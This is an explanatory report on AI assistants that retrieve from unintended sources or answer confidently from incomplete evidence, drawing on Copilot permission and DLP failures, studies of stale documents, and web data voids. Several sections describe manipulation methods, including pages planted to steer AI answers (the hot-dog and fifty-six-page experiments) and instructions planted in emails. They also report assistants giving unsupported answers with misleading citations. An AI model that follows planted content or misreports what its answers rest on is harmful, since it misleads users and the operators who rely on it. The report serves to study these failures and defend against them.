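# AI systems that retrieve from unintended sources and answer confidently from incomplete evidence

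## What are the two failures, and where in a system do they occur?

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. A company's staff assistant searches the company's documents, a web search assistant searches the public web, and an agent, which works through a task in many steps, searches whatever its tools can access. The usual design has been called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) since 2020. Software first searches a collection for passages related to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages. This makes up for the model's training, which stops at some date and seldom includes an organisation's private records.

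Two failures of these systems concern the evidence behind an answer. The system can draw on material that its operator (the organisation that sets it up and decides what it may use and do) did not mean it to use, or it can give a fluent, definite answer when the material it found does not contain one. A person who sees only the answer will struggle to tell either failure from a good answer.

### From documents to an answer

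Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, often one or a few paragraphs long. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An index stores the vectors alongside the text. Splitting can already cause errors, for example by separating a table of entitlements from the heading that restricts it to certain staff.

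When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and the search engine ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. In Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, the documentation for a commercial search service, the example vectors have 1,536 numbers, and a setting called k determines how many of the nearest passages are returned. Some systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings. Filters remove certain results, such as those the user isn't allowed to open (permission filtering). The remaining passages, which researchers call the context, go to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from them, often adding citations. An agent repeats this process, and each time it either answers or searches again.

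A vector search returns the k nearest passages however distant they are, whereas a keyword search returns nothing if no document contains the term. Microsoft warns that even nonsensical queries can get results. Relevant and irrelevant results may also have similar scores. In a sample response to a query about full-text search, the product Azure Search scores 0.800 and a media product scores 0.787. An operator can set a minimum score, but Microsoft advises this only for pure vector searches, because merged rankings produce small and volatile scores. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks the requested page, with similarity search, which has no equivalent signal.

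The retrieved context can be incomplete even when the collection is not. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on auditing such systems, describes a research assistant that answers a question about a central bank's announcement from the policy statement and the lead news story. It overlooks the updated projections, the press-conference transcript and the recorded dissents, all of which are in the same collection. Large commercial indexes hold a hundred million passages or more, and operators typically have no record of which passages each question needs. When an answer is poor, they are therefore unsure whether the search or the model was at fault.

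### Intended and unintended sources

Intended sources are the documents, sites or records that the operator means the system to answer from. Anything else that an answer draws on is an unintended source, and five kinds turn up in practice:

- Forbidden material, such as a salary file that the person asking has no right to open.
- Material that is outdated or about the wrong subject. A superseded handbook belongs here, and so does a sister company's policy. The text may be accurate about something, just not about what the person wanted to know.
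- Unreliable material, for example a joke on a forum or a page that somebody wrote to steer AI answers.
- Material outside the task's rules. An agent under test that finds the answer key online may have read a public and perfectly accurate page, but the task was to work the answer out.
- The model's training memory: what it can state from training alone, without looking anything up. Researchers say "parametric knowledge".

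These unintended sources enter the system at different points. A permission filter can block the salary file, but it will let the superseded handbook through because everyone in the company may open it. Information the model learned in training never passes through the index, so document filters can't block it.

Operators specify the intended sources through settings, which can allow more sources than they appear to. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building workplace assistants, an operator can add uploaded files, chosen websites and SharePoint sites, which the assistant searches with the access rights of the person asking. Microsoft explains that a separate setting extends the search to every public website that Bing indexes and mixes the results with those from the chosen sites. Another setting allows the assistant to use "general knowledge", meaning what the model learned in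 training. According to Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent*, the assistant then attempts questions even when nobody has supplied the information needed to answer them.

Restricting an assistant's sources in its settings does not always stop it from using others. An undated Microsoft support article describes an assistant that seemed to mix knowledge from its training into its answers after a customer had disabled general knowledge. Wong (2025), in *Generative answers node “Search only selected sources” still uses unselected sources*, reported answers that drew on company documents outside the selection, and a Microsoft moderator replied that the product works this way by design.

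### What counts as enough evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a precise test for the other failure, answering confidently from incomplete evidence. A question Q and a context C have sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can run it before the model answers.

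A "plausible" answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, whether or not it is true. The test measures whether the evidence is complete, not whether it is trustworthy, so a context full of errors can be sufficient, and an old policy document can be as sufficient as a new one.

The definition is fairly strict about inference. A reader may combine facts over up to four steps but may not supply a connection that the context lacks. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context places Ali in Paris. Joren and colleagues count that context as insufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient.

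Relevance is a much weaker property than sufficiency. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a shorter account of the same research, illustrates the difference with a trivia question: which famous laboratory housed Room 404, the room that gave the "Page Not Found" error its name? One passage puts the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory. That passage is sufficient even if the story about the room is a legend. Another passage explains that a 404 error means a server cannot find a page, and lists the usual causes, such as a mistyped address. Because it is about 404 errors, a similarity search could well rank it highly, but it contains nothing about a laboratory.

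Chen and colleagues sort such shortfalls into three patterns. The evidence can omit part of what the question needs, stay on topic without answering the question, or spread the answer over several passages, none of which is enough alone. Their example asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. A passage naming Bong Joon-ho as director and another giving his birth year, 1969, are together enough to answer. If the second passage is replaced with one about an award the film won in 2019, the context still includes the right film, the right person and a year, but not his birth year.

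### One question, answered four ways

An invented American company's current policy gives full-time staff 16 weeks of parental leave and part-time staff 10, on separate pages. An employee who works 20 hours a week asks the company's AI staff assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave do part-time employees get?" The right answer is 10, with a citation to the current part-time page. The assistant could easily give four other answers.

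The assistant might find an old handbook that nobody removed from the index, with a line granting part-time staff six weeks. That line may rank above the newer page because it matches the question almost word for word, and similarity in meaning doesn't show which edition is in force. British employers, for example, had to revise outdated handbooks before 6 April 2026, when paternity leave and unpaid parental leave became available from the first day of a job, according to the government's guidance *Paternity Leave and Unpaid Parental Leave*.

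If the assistant also searches the web, it might answer "12 weeks" and cite the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28* (2025). The fact sheet is genuine and does state that eligible employees may take up to 12 workweeks of job-protected leave in a 12-month period. But this is a legal minimum, and the company's own policy may differ. The leave is also unpaid unless the employee has paid leave to use. Eligibility also requires at least 1,250 hours of work in the previous 12 months, or about 24 hours a week, so someone who works 20 hours a week (1,040 hours a year) does not qualify.

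The model might also find nothing useful and write "12 weeks" from training memory. Or it might write "18 weeks", the British allowance of unpaid leave for each child. Either answer could be worded exactly like one supported by a document.

Finally, the search might return only the current policy's page on full-time staff, which is an intended and up-to-date source. The model could drop the qualifier and answer "16 weeks", or assume that half the hours earn half the leave and answer "eight". The page supports neither answer. Halving can be wrong. For example, the British government's page *Unpaid parental leave* defines a "week" as three days for someone who works three days a week, so part-time staff get the same number of weeks, but shorter ones. The assistant should have reported the 16 weeks for full-time staff and added that it had found nothing on part-time staff.

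### Four combinations

Whether the source was intended and whether the evidence was sufficient are separate questions, and the leave example can fill every box.

| | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended source | Current part-time page, "ten weeks": no failure | Current full-time page, "16 weeks": a confident answer from incomplete evidence |
| Unintended source | Old handbook, "six weeks": wrong source, complete evidence | Training memory after a fruitless search, "12 weeks": both failures |

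Insufficient evidence in the context does no harm by itself. The failure happens when the system answers anyway. Abstention, which means declining to answer or naming what is missing, is the correct behaviour in the right-hand column. In the top left box it would be an error, called over-refusal, because the context supports an answer.

The public fact sheet is hard to classify. The employee obviously meant the company's own policy, which the fact sheet does not contain. But the question as typed mentions no employer, and the fact sheet plausibly answers it. An automatic check based only on the typed words may therefore accept the fact sheet, though any colleague in the personnel office would reject it.

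Training memory belongs in the bottom right box when the passages lack the answer and the model supplies one from memory, a source the operator did not intend. It belongs in the bottom left when the passages contain an answer but the model uses its memory anyway. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, detected this by replacing a value in the passages, such as a year, with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original value had used its memory, while one that reported the false value had used the passages. Across six open models of up to 15 billion parameters, memory accounted for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. In the two models where they varied the size of the change, memory's share was higher when the change was larger.

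Citations did not reveal which claims came from memory, since between 89% and 100% of those claims had one in the four larger models. Abbas and colleagues therefore distinguish a correct citation, where the cited passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the passage also influenced what the model wrote. Readers who open the cited passage can check only whether the citation is correct.

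### Why "hallucination" is too loose a word

People commonly use "hallucination" for any false or invented statement by a language model, but the word fits the two failures badly. The answer of six weeks, taken from the old handbook, is false, although the model invented nothing and reported the passage accurately. A model can also misread a complete, current page and write "100 weeks". Most people would call that a hallucination, even though the model had the right source and enough evidence.

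Conversely, an answer can be correct even when the retrieved evidence doesn't support it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a model that is asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, receives a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and answers "William Shakespeare". The answer is correct, but the reader cannot verify it from that document. A model can also reach an unsupported correct answer by luck. Joren and colleagues found that some correct answers on insufficient context came from yes-or-no questions, where a guess succeeds half the time, and others from ambiguous questions where the model happened to pick the expected reading.

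Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, distinguish a "factual hallucination", which is a wrong answer, from a "grounding violation", which is an answer the collection doesn't support, whether or not it is right. They tested three commercial systems on a collection of 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 questions, and found that 18 of the documents lacked the fact needed to answer their questions. They asked each system those 18 questions three times. The systems gave 74 answers that the collection didn't support, 53 of them from one system, and 45 of the 74 were factually correct. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products, but they have released the transcripts and the grading.

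An ordinary accuracy score would have counted those 45 answers as correct. The questions were about public facts, which are likely to be in a model's training data. That data would usually contain no correct information about a company's leave policy, and Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behavior to produce confident fabrications in such cases, though they did not test private documents.

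## How do workplace assistants come to use documents they were not meant to use?

An assistant can draw on an unintended source within the company's own files because file permissions are broader than intended, a rule meant to keep certain documents away from it fails, or it confuses two nearly identical records. Tighter permissions would fix only the first problem. They would not have stopped Microsoft's assistant from summarising confidential emails in early 2026, because the people who saw the summaries already had access to the emails.

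### Permissions that are too broad

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is designed to show employees only what they already have permission to view. But many employees can view far more than anyone intended, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), in Fortune. The causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links, and groups whose access nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this "oversharing" and counts it among the most common risks for companies that introduce Copilot.

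John describes a fictional video sketch that illustrates a real mechanism. An employee asks Copilot for help with her goals for the first quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. For this to happen, someone only has to save the plan in a folder that all staff can open. A search for her role and the coming quarter could well rank the plan highly, since it deals with both. The permission filter then lets it through because her account has access to it, even if she doesn't know the file exists.

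Without an assistant, she would have had to look for it herself, and few people spend hours searching through old folders. Michael Bargury, co-founder and chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that permission systems relied on the effort involved to deter curious employees, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". He also said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software for policing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the warning.

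Syskit, ShareGate, CoreView and Augmentt, whose 2026 surveys give some idea of how common the problem is, also sell tools for managing or securing Microsoft 365.

For Syskit's *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at large British and American organisations between May and July. Some 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions first, as Poireault reported in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (2026). In 41% of organisations, all staff had unrestricted access to certain SharePoint sites (shared company sites for files and pages). About a third had files shared with "Everyone", and a similar share said former employees' files were still available to current users.

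In Syskit's survey, 91% of respondents were confident that AI would show people only what they were authorised to see, yet 58% admitted that departments could open confidential content that they shouldn't see. Both can be true, because an assistant that follows the permissions exactly can still show people confidential content if the permissions are wrong.

Some assistants don't check the permissions of the person asking. In Syskit's survey, 9% of organisations let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. If a personnel manager sets up such an agent and shares it with a team, its answers may draw on files that only the manager can open.

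In a ShareGate survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders in the United States, Canada and Europe, 29% reported that their organisations had experienced what ShareGate calls AI-driven data exposure (Lagonsin, *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms*, 2026). The exposed material included customer records, internal documents and personnel files, according to the company's press release, *Nearly 1 in 3 Organizations Report AI-Driven Data Exposure Incidents*, published in the Manchester Times. HRD's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 86% of organisations cleaned up content before deploying AI, but only about half reviewed content and permissions across the whole organisation.

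Augmentt's figure is higher. In August 2026 it surveyed 193 people who work for managed service providers, firms that run other companies' IT, and 47% had seen an exposure or a near miss involving AI in a client's system within a year, according to PPC Land. This does not mean that 47% of companies had a problem, because one provider may look after dozens of clients and the figure includes near misses.

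CoreView's survey is mainly about worry. Palmer's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Sources differ on what another figure, 73%, represents. Palmer describes it as the share of delaying organisations that gave this fear as their reason, while CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes it as the share concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Neither version measures actual exposure.

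None of these surveys measures how often an assistant answers from a file that it should not use. The exposure figures depend on what respondents noticed and what they counted as an incident. Syskit's most alarming figure is that 90% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected incident within two years, but only 39% had confirmed one. The figure also covers every kind of faulty setting or excessive access in Microsoft 365, with or without AI. The figures on reviews are more believable, because respondents know whether they carried out a review and have little reason to understate it. In two separate surveys, about half or fewer had done a full one.

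### An exclusion rule that failed

Permissions determine which people may open a document. An organisation may also want to stop the assistant from using a document, whoever is asking. In Microsoft 365, this takes two settings. A sensitivity label tags an email or file as, for example, "Confidential". A data loss prevention (DLP) rule then determines how Microsoft's software handles items with that label, in this case by excluding them from Copilot. The author of a confidential email can still open it, but Copilot should not use its contents in an answer.

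*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office365ITPros, 2026), an article on a site for Microsoft 365 administrators, shows the rule working. The writer sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. So even when the rule worked, it did not hide the message's existence, at least from its sender.

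In early 2026, Copilot picked up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, which Microsoft attributed to a "code issue" in service advisory CW1226324. Other folders did not appear to be affected. The advisory, as quoted by Windows Central, describes Copilot summarising labelled messages even where a data loss prevention (DLP) policy was in place, so the customers' settings were not at fault. Office365ITPros pointed out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so this looked like an easy case to test before release. The writer also wanted Microsoft to explain whether the error had always existed or had come in with a later change.

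Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February and said on 10 February that it was rolling out a fix. The technology site BleepingComputer brought the case to wider attention on 18 February. Microsoft planned its next update for 24 February and expected the fix to be complete by then.

VentureBeat describes this as a four-week exposure starting on 21 January, but the start and end dates are uncertain because the error must have existed before customers could report it, and some organisations had the fix before others. VentureBeat also attributes the discovery to Microsoft's advisory, whereas Office365ITPros credits customers who had complained almost two weeks earlier.

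It is unclear how many organisations were affected or what data Copilot processed, as Microsoft had not disclosed either. Britain's National Health Service was affected and logged the problem under its own incident number, according to VentureBeat. Copilot had 15 million paid seats at the time, but that number is a poor guide to the scale, since the error mattered only where an organisation had set up such a rule and users had labelled their messages. Customers could not tell from their own security tools whether they were affected, because these tools watch a company's computers and network traffic, while Copilot retrieved and summarised the emails inside Microsoft's infrastructure. VentureBeat therefore recommends regular checks with labelled test messages.

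Microsoft replied that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", as Underhill reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026). WFMD published a fuller version of the statement, which specifies that users had written the emails themselves and that the messages were in their own Drafts and Sent Items folders in desktop Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and so other people's emails too. The user would normally have received those emails as well, so Microsoft's point about access still holds.

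Some accounts of the case go further than the evidence. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, refers to "unauthorized access to private emails". AI generated that text, and the published accounts do not describe anyone reading a colleague's confidential mail through the error.

Still, Microsoft's reply misses the purpose of the rule. Customers already had permissions to control what each employee could read, and they added the DLP rule to control what the AI could process. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* describes these settings as a way to keep AI away from sensitive material. Office365ITPros insisted that "a policy is a policy", though it accepted that drafts matter less because nobody else has seen them.

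The objection is sound. A law firm might promise a client that no AI tool will process the client's correspondence. If Copilot summarises one of those emails, the firm has broken its promise, even if only the lawyer who wrote the email sees the summary. The lawyer might also paste the summary into an unlabelled document, where the rule would no longer apply. This is less serious than showing the email to a stranger, but the control that customers had chosen still failed.

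The rule also had gaps by design. Microsoft's notice *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced on 19 February that from mid-April the block would cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in every storage location, including users' own devices.

Attackers can cause similar exposures by a separate method, planting instructions in an email that the assistant later retrieves and follows.

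### The wrong record among similar ones

Sometimes an employee is allowed to open every document and no rule excludes any of them, but only one has the right answer. Businesses keep many near-copies, such as annual statements, amended contracts and quarterly filings, which may differ only in a date and a few numbers. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". As with the old leave handbook, a vector search without information about dates cannot identify which version applies. The paper cites an earlier test in which plain RAG correctly answered 58% of questions about document versions, compared with 90% for VersionRAG, a system that records how each document changed.

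A model may use the wrong record even when the search succeeds. In *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (2026), Sugue reported that Seekr, an American company that sells AI software, studied this with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Seekr tested two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, under three conditions.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
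|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% correct | 92.5% correct |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

The models still made a few errors when given only the correct statement, and these cannot have come from confusing two statements. Adding statements from other years reduced correct answers from 76 to 68 for Llama and from 74 to 70 for Qwen. The correct statement was still there, so the search did not cause the drop. Seekr used attribution, a method that tracks the source behind each answer, and found that models sometimes relied on a plausible statement from the wrong year.

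The fall in the last row is much larger, and Seekr attributes most of it to the search selecting the wrong record. That row isn't directly comparable with the others because it excludes questions the models did not answer. An assistant that often abstains and still gets more than 60% of its answers wrong is unreliable for questions about a set of accounts.

The study is small. Qwen's score dropped by four questions between the first two conditions, which could easily be chance. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the best models of late 2026 would confuse two statements. Seekr also has an interest in the result. Its *AI & LLM Reference* lists SeekrGuard, a product for evaluating AI models, and a post on its blog argues that companies need to see every influence on a model's output. The study suggests much the same need. However, Seekr did not claim a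 universal error rate, and the same pattern appeared in both models.

In *FinRank*, another study of financial records, Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,185 questions about the filings of 22 companies and identified the passages a system should find for each. They warn that similar facts recur across periods and comparable firms, so even a numerically correct answer can rest on the wrong evidence. If a company reported the same revenue in two years, a system could use the wrong year's report and still pass an accuracy test.

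*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared three ways of answering 20 questions from American company filings. On questions that a single document could answer, vector search passed only 3 of 15 attempts, although the researchers had expected it to do best on these. A knowledge graph, which stores companies and people as linked entries, passed all 15. In the third method, the model wrote queries for an ordinary database. This method produced all six of the study's confident false answers, each time by treating different people with the same surname as one person. These errors show that replacing vector search with exact database queries doesn't prevent such mix-ups, but they don't show how common the mix-ups are, because the researchers deliberately chose surnames that several people in the filings shared.

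Outdated documents cause a similar problem, and they can do harm even when the model could answer correctly without them. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where a once-correct answer is now wrong. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies for four decades. An older legal memo that relies on *Chevron* may accurately describe the law of its time.

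The researchers, from the University of Southern Denmark, first asked each question without any documents and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then inserted one outdated passage, asked again, and counted how many answers became wrong. In one experiment, the passage gave its year and the old recommendation, with no instruction to trust it. A Qwen model got 37% of the questions wrong and a Llama model 30%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their own knowledge, the rates rose to 75% and 66%. For each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

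Operators often give such an instruction to stop a model from answering from its training memory. It works well when the document is current, with the models following up-to-date passages in 97% to 100% of trials. But the instruction also makes them more likely to follow a superseded passage.

Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction in place, Llama-70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers, while the rates for software questions ranged from 17% to 35% across four models. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5, a newer and more accurate model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document. The researchers chose questions whose answers had changed and supplied only the old version, so these figures don't estimate how often a workplace assistant goes wrong. A real search might return both versions. But a model asked about a company's own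 policies usually has no correct answer from training to compare with an old handbook.

A date on a document does not always prevent a model from relying on it after it is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases and gave four models the same old evidence twice, once with a question dated while the evidence was still valid and once with a question dated after that. Changing only the question date made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the evidence stopped applying, Qwen-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on whether the prompt gave this information in a sentence or a small table. Smaller models improved less. An old handbook with "2023" on its cover is therefore riskier than one with a note that a new edition replaced it on 1 January.

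An operator also can't simply tell the system to prefer the newest document. Someone who asks what a contract required in 2023 needs the 2023 version, and Seekr's questions about past Treasury statements also need older versions. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about an archive of scanned Treasury records. Its instructions require agents to use the most recent revision of a figure unless the question names a date or a document, and not to rely on the first matching value they find.

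## Why do web search assistants rely on unreliable pages?

Web search assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity draw on pages that anyone can publish, and no person reviews which ones they pick. This mostly works on well-covered subjects. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that many chatbots with web search could answer factual questions about same-day news with 94% to 96% accuracy. Accuracy fell to as low as 19% on the kinds of flawed questions that real users often ask, such as those with a false premise.

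### From a question to a few pages

The assistant first decides whether to search. If so, it writes one or more queries, which may differ from the user's words, and sends them to a search engine. It reads some of the returned pages, may search again, and then writes an answer. Google told reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can merge the results of several related searches that the user never typed.

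*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a page can appear in an assistant's answer. The assistant can repeat the page's content with a link, repeat it without a link, or list the link without using the content.

Search engines rank pages partly by how well they match the query and partly by signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. Thousands of pages discuss Plato, so a bad one seldom ranks near the top when someone asks about him. Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for children. Only the seller has written about Ulvexa, so the seller's page matches the query almost perfectly and has no competition.

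Who wrote a page seems to have little effect on whether a search assistant retrieves it. Guerra and colleagues compared relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved for 282 difficult research questions with relevant pages that it missed. Pages that used technical terms correctly had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, and pages with statistics near the top had 2.1 times the odds, but anyone can add both to an invented page. Pages with a clear author, organisation or date had slightly lower odds than others (0.88 times). These are correlations, so they don't show that naming an author makes ChatGPT less likely to retrieve a page.

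### Data voids

A data void is a query for which few or no reliable pages exist, so that whatever page does exist fills the results. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem in search engines in 2019 and identified five situations that people exploit:

- Breaking news. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups were online before any official information.
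- Newly coined terms, where the only pages come from whoever coined them.
- Outdated terms that people still search for but reliable publishers have stopped using.
- Different wordings for one subject. In 2018, "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate sets of pages.
- Loaded questions that assume a conspiracy which reliable sources have never addressed.

A subject can also be well covered in one language and barely covered in another. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found that Hindi users got less reliable answers, and it attributed the gap to the search infrastructure rather than the models.

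In a data void, both failures happen together. The assistant answers from a page that its operator would probably not have chosen, and that page is the only evidence available. On an ordinary results page, the parent might notice that the only results were a sales site and an obscure forum. The parent would not see this in the assistant's answer unless the model included it.

An automatic check for sufficient context would not catch the problem, because a page's claim that Ulvexa is safe for children is a plausible answer, whether or not it is true. The parent lacks a second, independent source. The assistant should have explained that it found only one page and that the seller probably wrote it.

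In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford describes an earlier finding that Google helped people assess misinformation when reliable links were available, but could increase their belief in a false claim when they weren't.

### The hot-dog experiment

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, created a data void and filled it himself. Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimisation (getting pages to rank highly), had told him that a single blog post could change AI tools' answers. Germain published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It ranked him first, based on a "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship" that does not exist. The other entrants were real reporters who had given permission and people he had made up, as he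 explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking. According to Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The other assistants sometimes mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", which seemed to work, apparently because the assistants accepted the page's own claim to be serious.

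He had chosen an easy target because nobody else had a reason to write about the topic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's search trends for it were a flat line.

The commercial examples in Germain's report matter more. Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search optimisation consultancy, showed him Google's AI results for "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey", drawn from press releases on paid distribution services. Chatha also said that a shoe company could publish its own list of the best waterproof shoes, put its brand first, and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. Germain told Scientific American that he had seen reviews of a medical product that came from a company's fake study, and financial advice taken from sponsored content. Unlike hot-dog eating, these subjects have existing coverage. Plenty of pages discuss hair transplants,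 but few compare the clinics independently.

The experiment shows that one page can be enough, but it is anecdotal. It covered one absurd topic rather than a sample of questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A copycat attempt failed when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article claiming to have won a later contest in Paris, and the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain attributes this to his BBC article and several blog posts, which had by then repeated his claim, if only to debunk it.

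Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. By late May, Google had expanded the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* treats this as a clarification of existing rules, while Ticong's (2026) *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* links the change to the BBC investigation. Gizmodo reported that sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

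Later checks were informal. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described the hot-dog article as deliberately fake. This is weak evidence of any fix, because searches could already find news coverage of the hoax. Germain had also published a less famous page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer at Scientific American searched for them, Google's AI Overview still presented his invented officers as real, including one said to direct traffic while spinning three hoops.

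### Fifty-six invented topics

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, ran a similar experiment with a proper sample. They invented 56 harmless falsehoods, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one web page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic, once in each of three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), producing 504 answers.

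The invented page appeared in 31% of the answers. A few of these only listed the link, but 149 repeated the page's content, and 109 of those (about 22% of all answers) gave no warning.

The choice of website made the largest difference. The researchers put 20 pages on an established domain more than six years old, and 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google by hand. They left another 15 on new sites for search engines to discover, and none of those appeared in an answer. Gemini picked up pages from the old domain in 78% of answers but from the hand-submitted sites in only 14%. For ChatGPT the two rates were similar, at 38% and 43%. Search engines therefore kept out some of the made-up content, but based on how visible the site was, not on whether the page was true.

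Claims attached to recent news events succeeded most often, and conspiracy questions least. Adding statistics, citations and similar features to a page made no detectable difference in this test, but only ten pages lacked them, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Sceptical questions did not reliably keep the invented page out, but they did make warnings more likely. ChatGPT flagged the content in 7 of 13 answers to sceptical questions, and Gemini flagged it in 1 of 18 answers to neutral ones.

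Every question contained the key terms or claim of a page that the researchers had planted, so the 31% is not an error rate for ordinary use. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. But a real campaign could publish many pages that appear to confirm one another, whereas Guerra and colleagues used only one per topic.

### Before and after a fact check

Breaking news creates a data void that lasts until somebody publishes a reliable account. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots before and after it published such an account. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before their article came out, then again afterwards.

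In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 from before publication and six from after. Some entries cover several models, and there is no total number of questions, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

Judging by their descriptions, 27 of the 33 earlier errors on the list involved pictures or video rather than the choice of web pages. In one, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair plane window as real. OpenAI objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of supplying the images. In the clearest case of reliance on an unreliable page, Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. A Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked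 to fake news articles as evidence.

The fact checks helped, but not always. After they were published, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave correct answers, but two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real.

Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the retest doesn't show what a Gemini user would have read on the first day.

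### Flooding or data voids?

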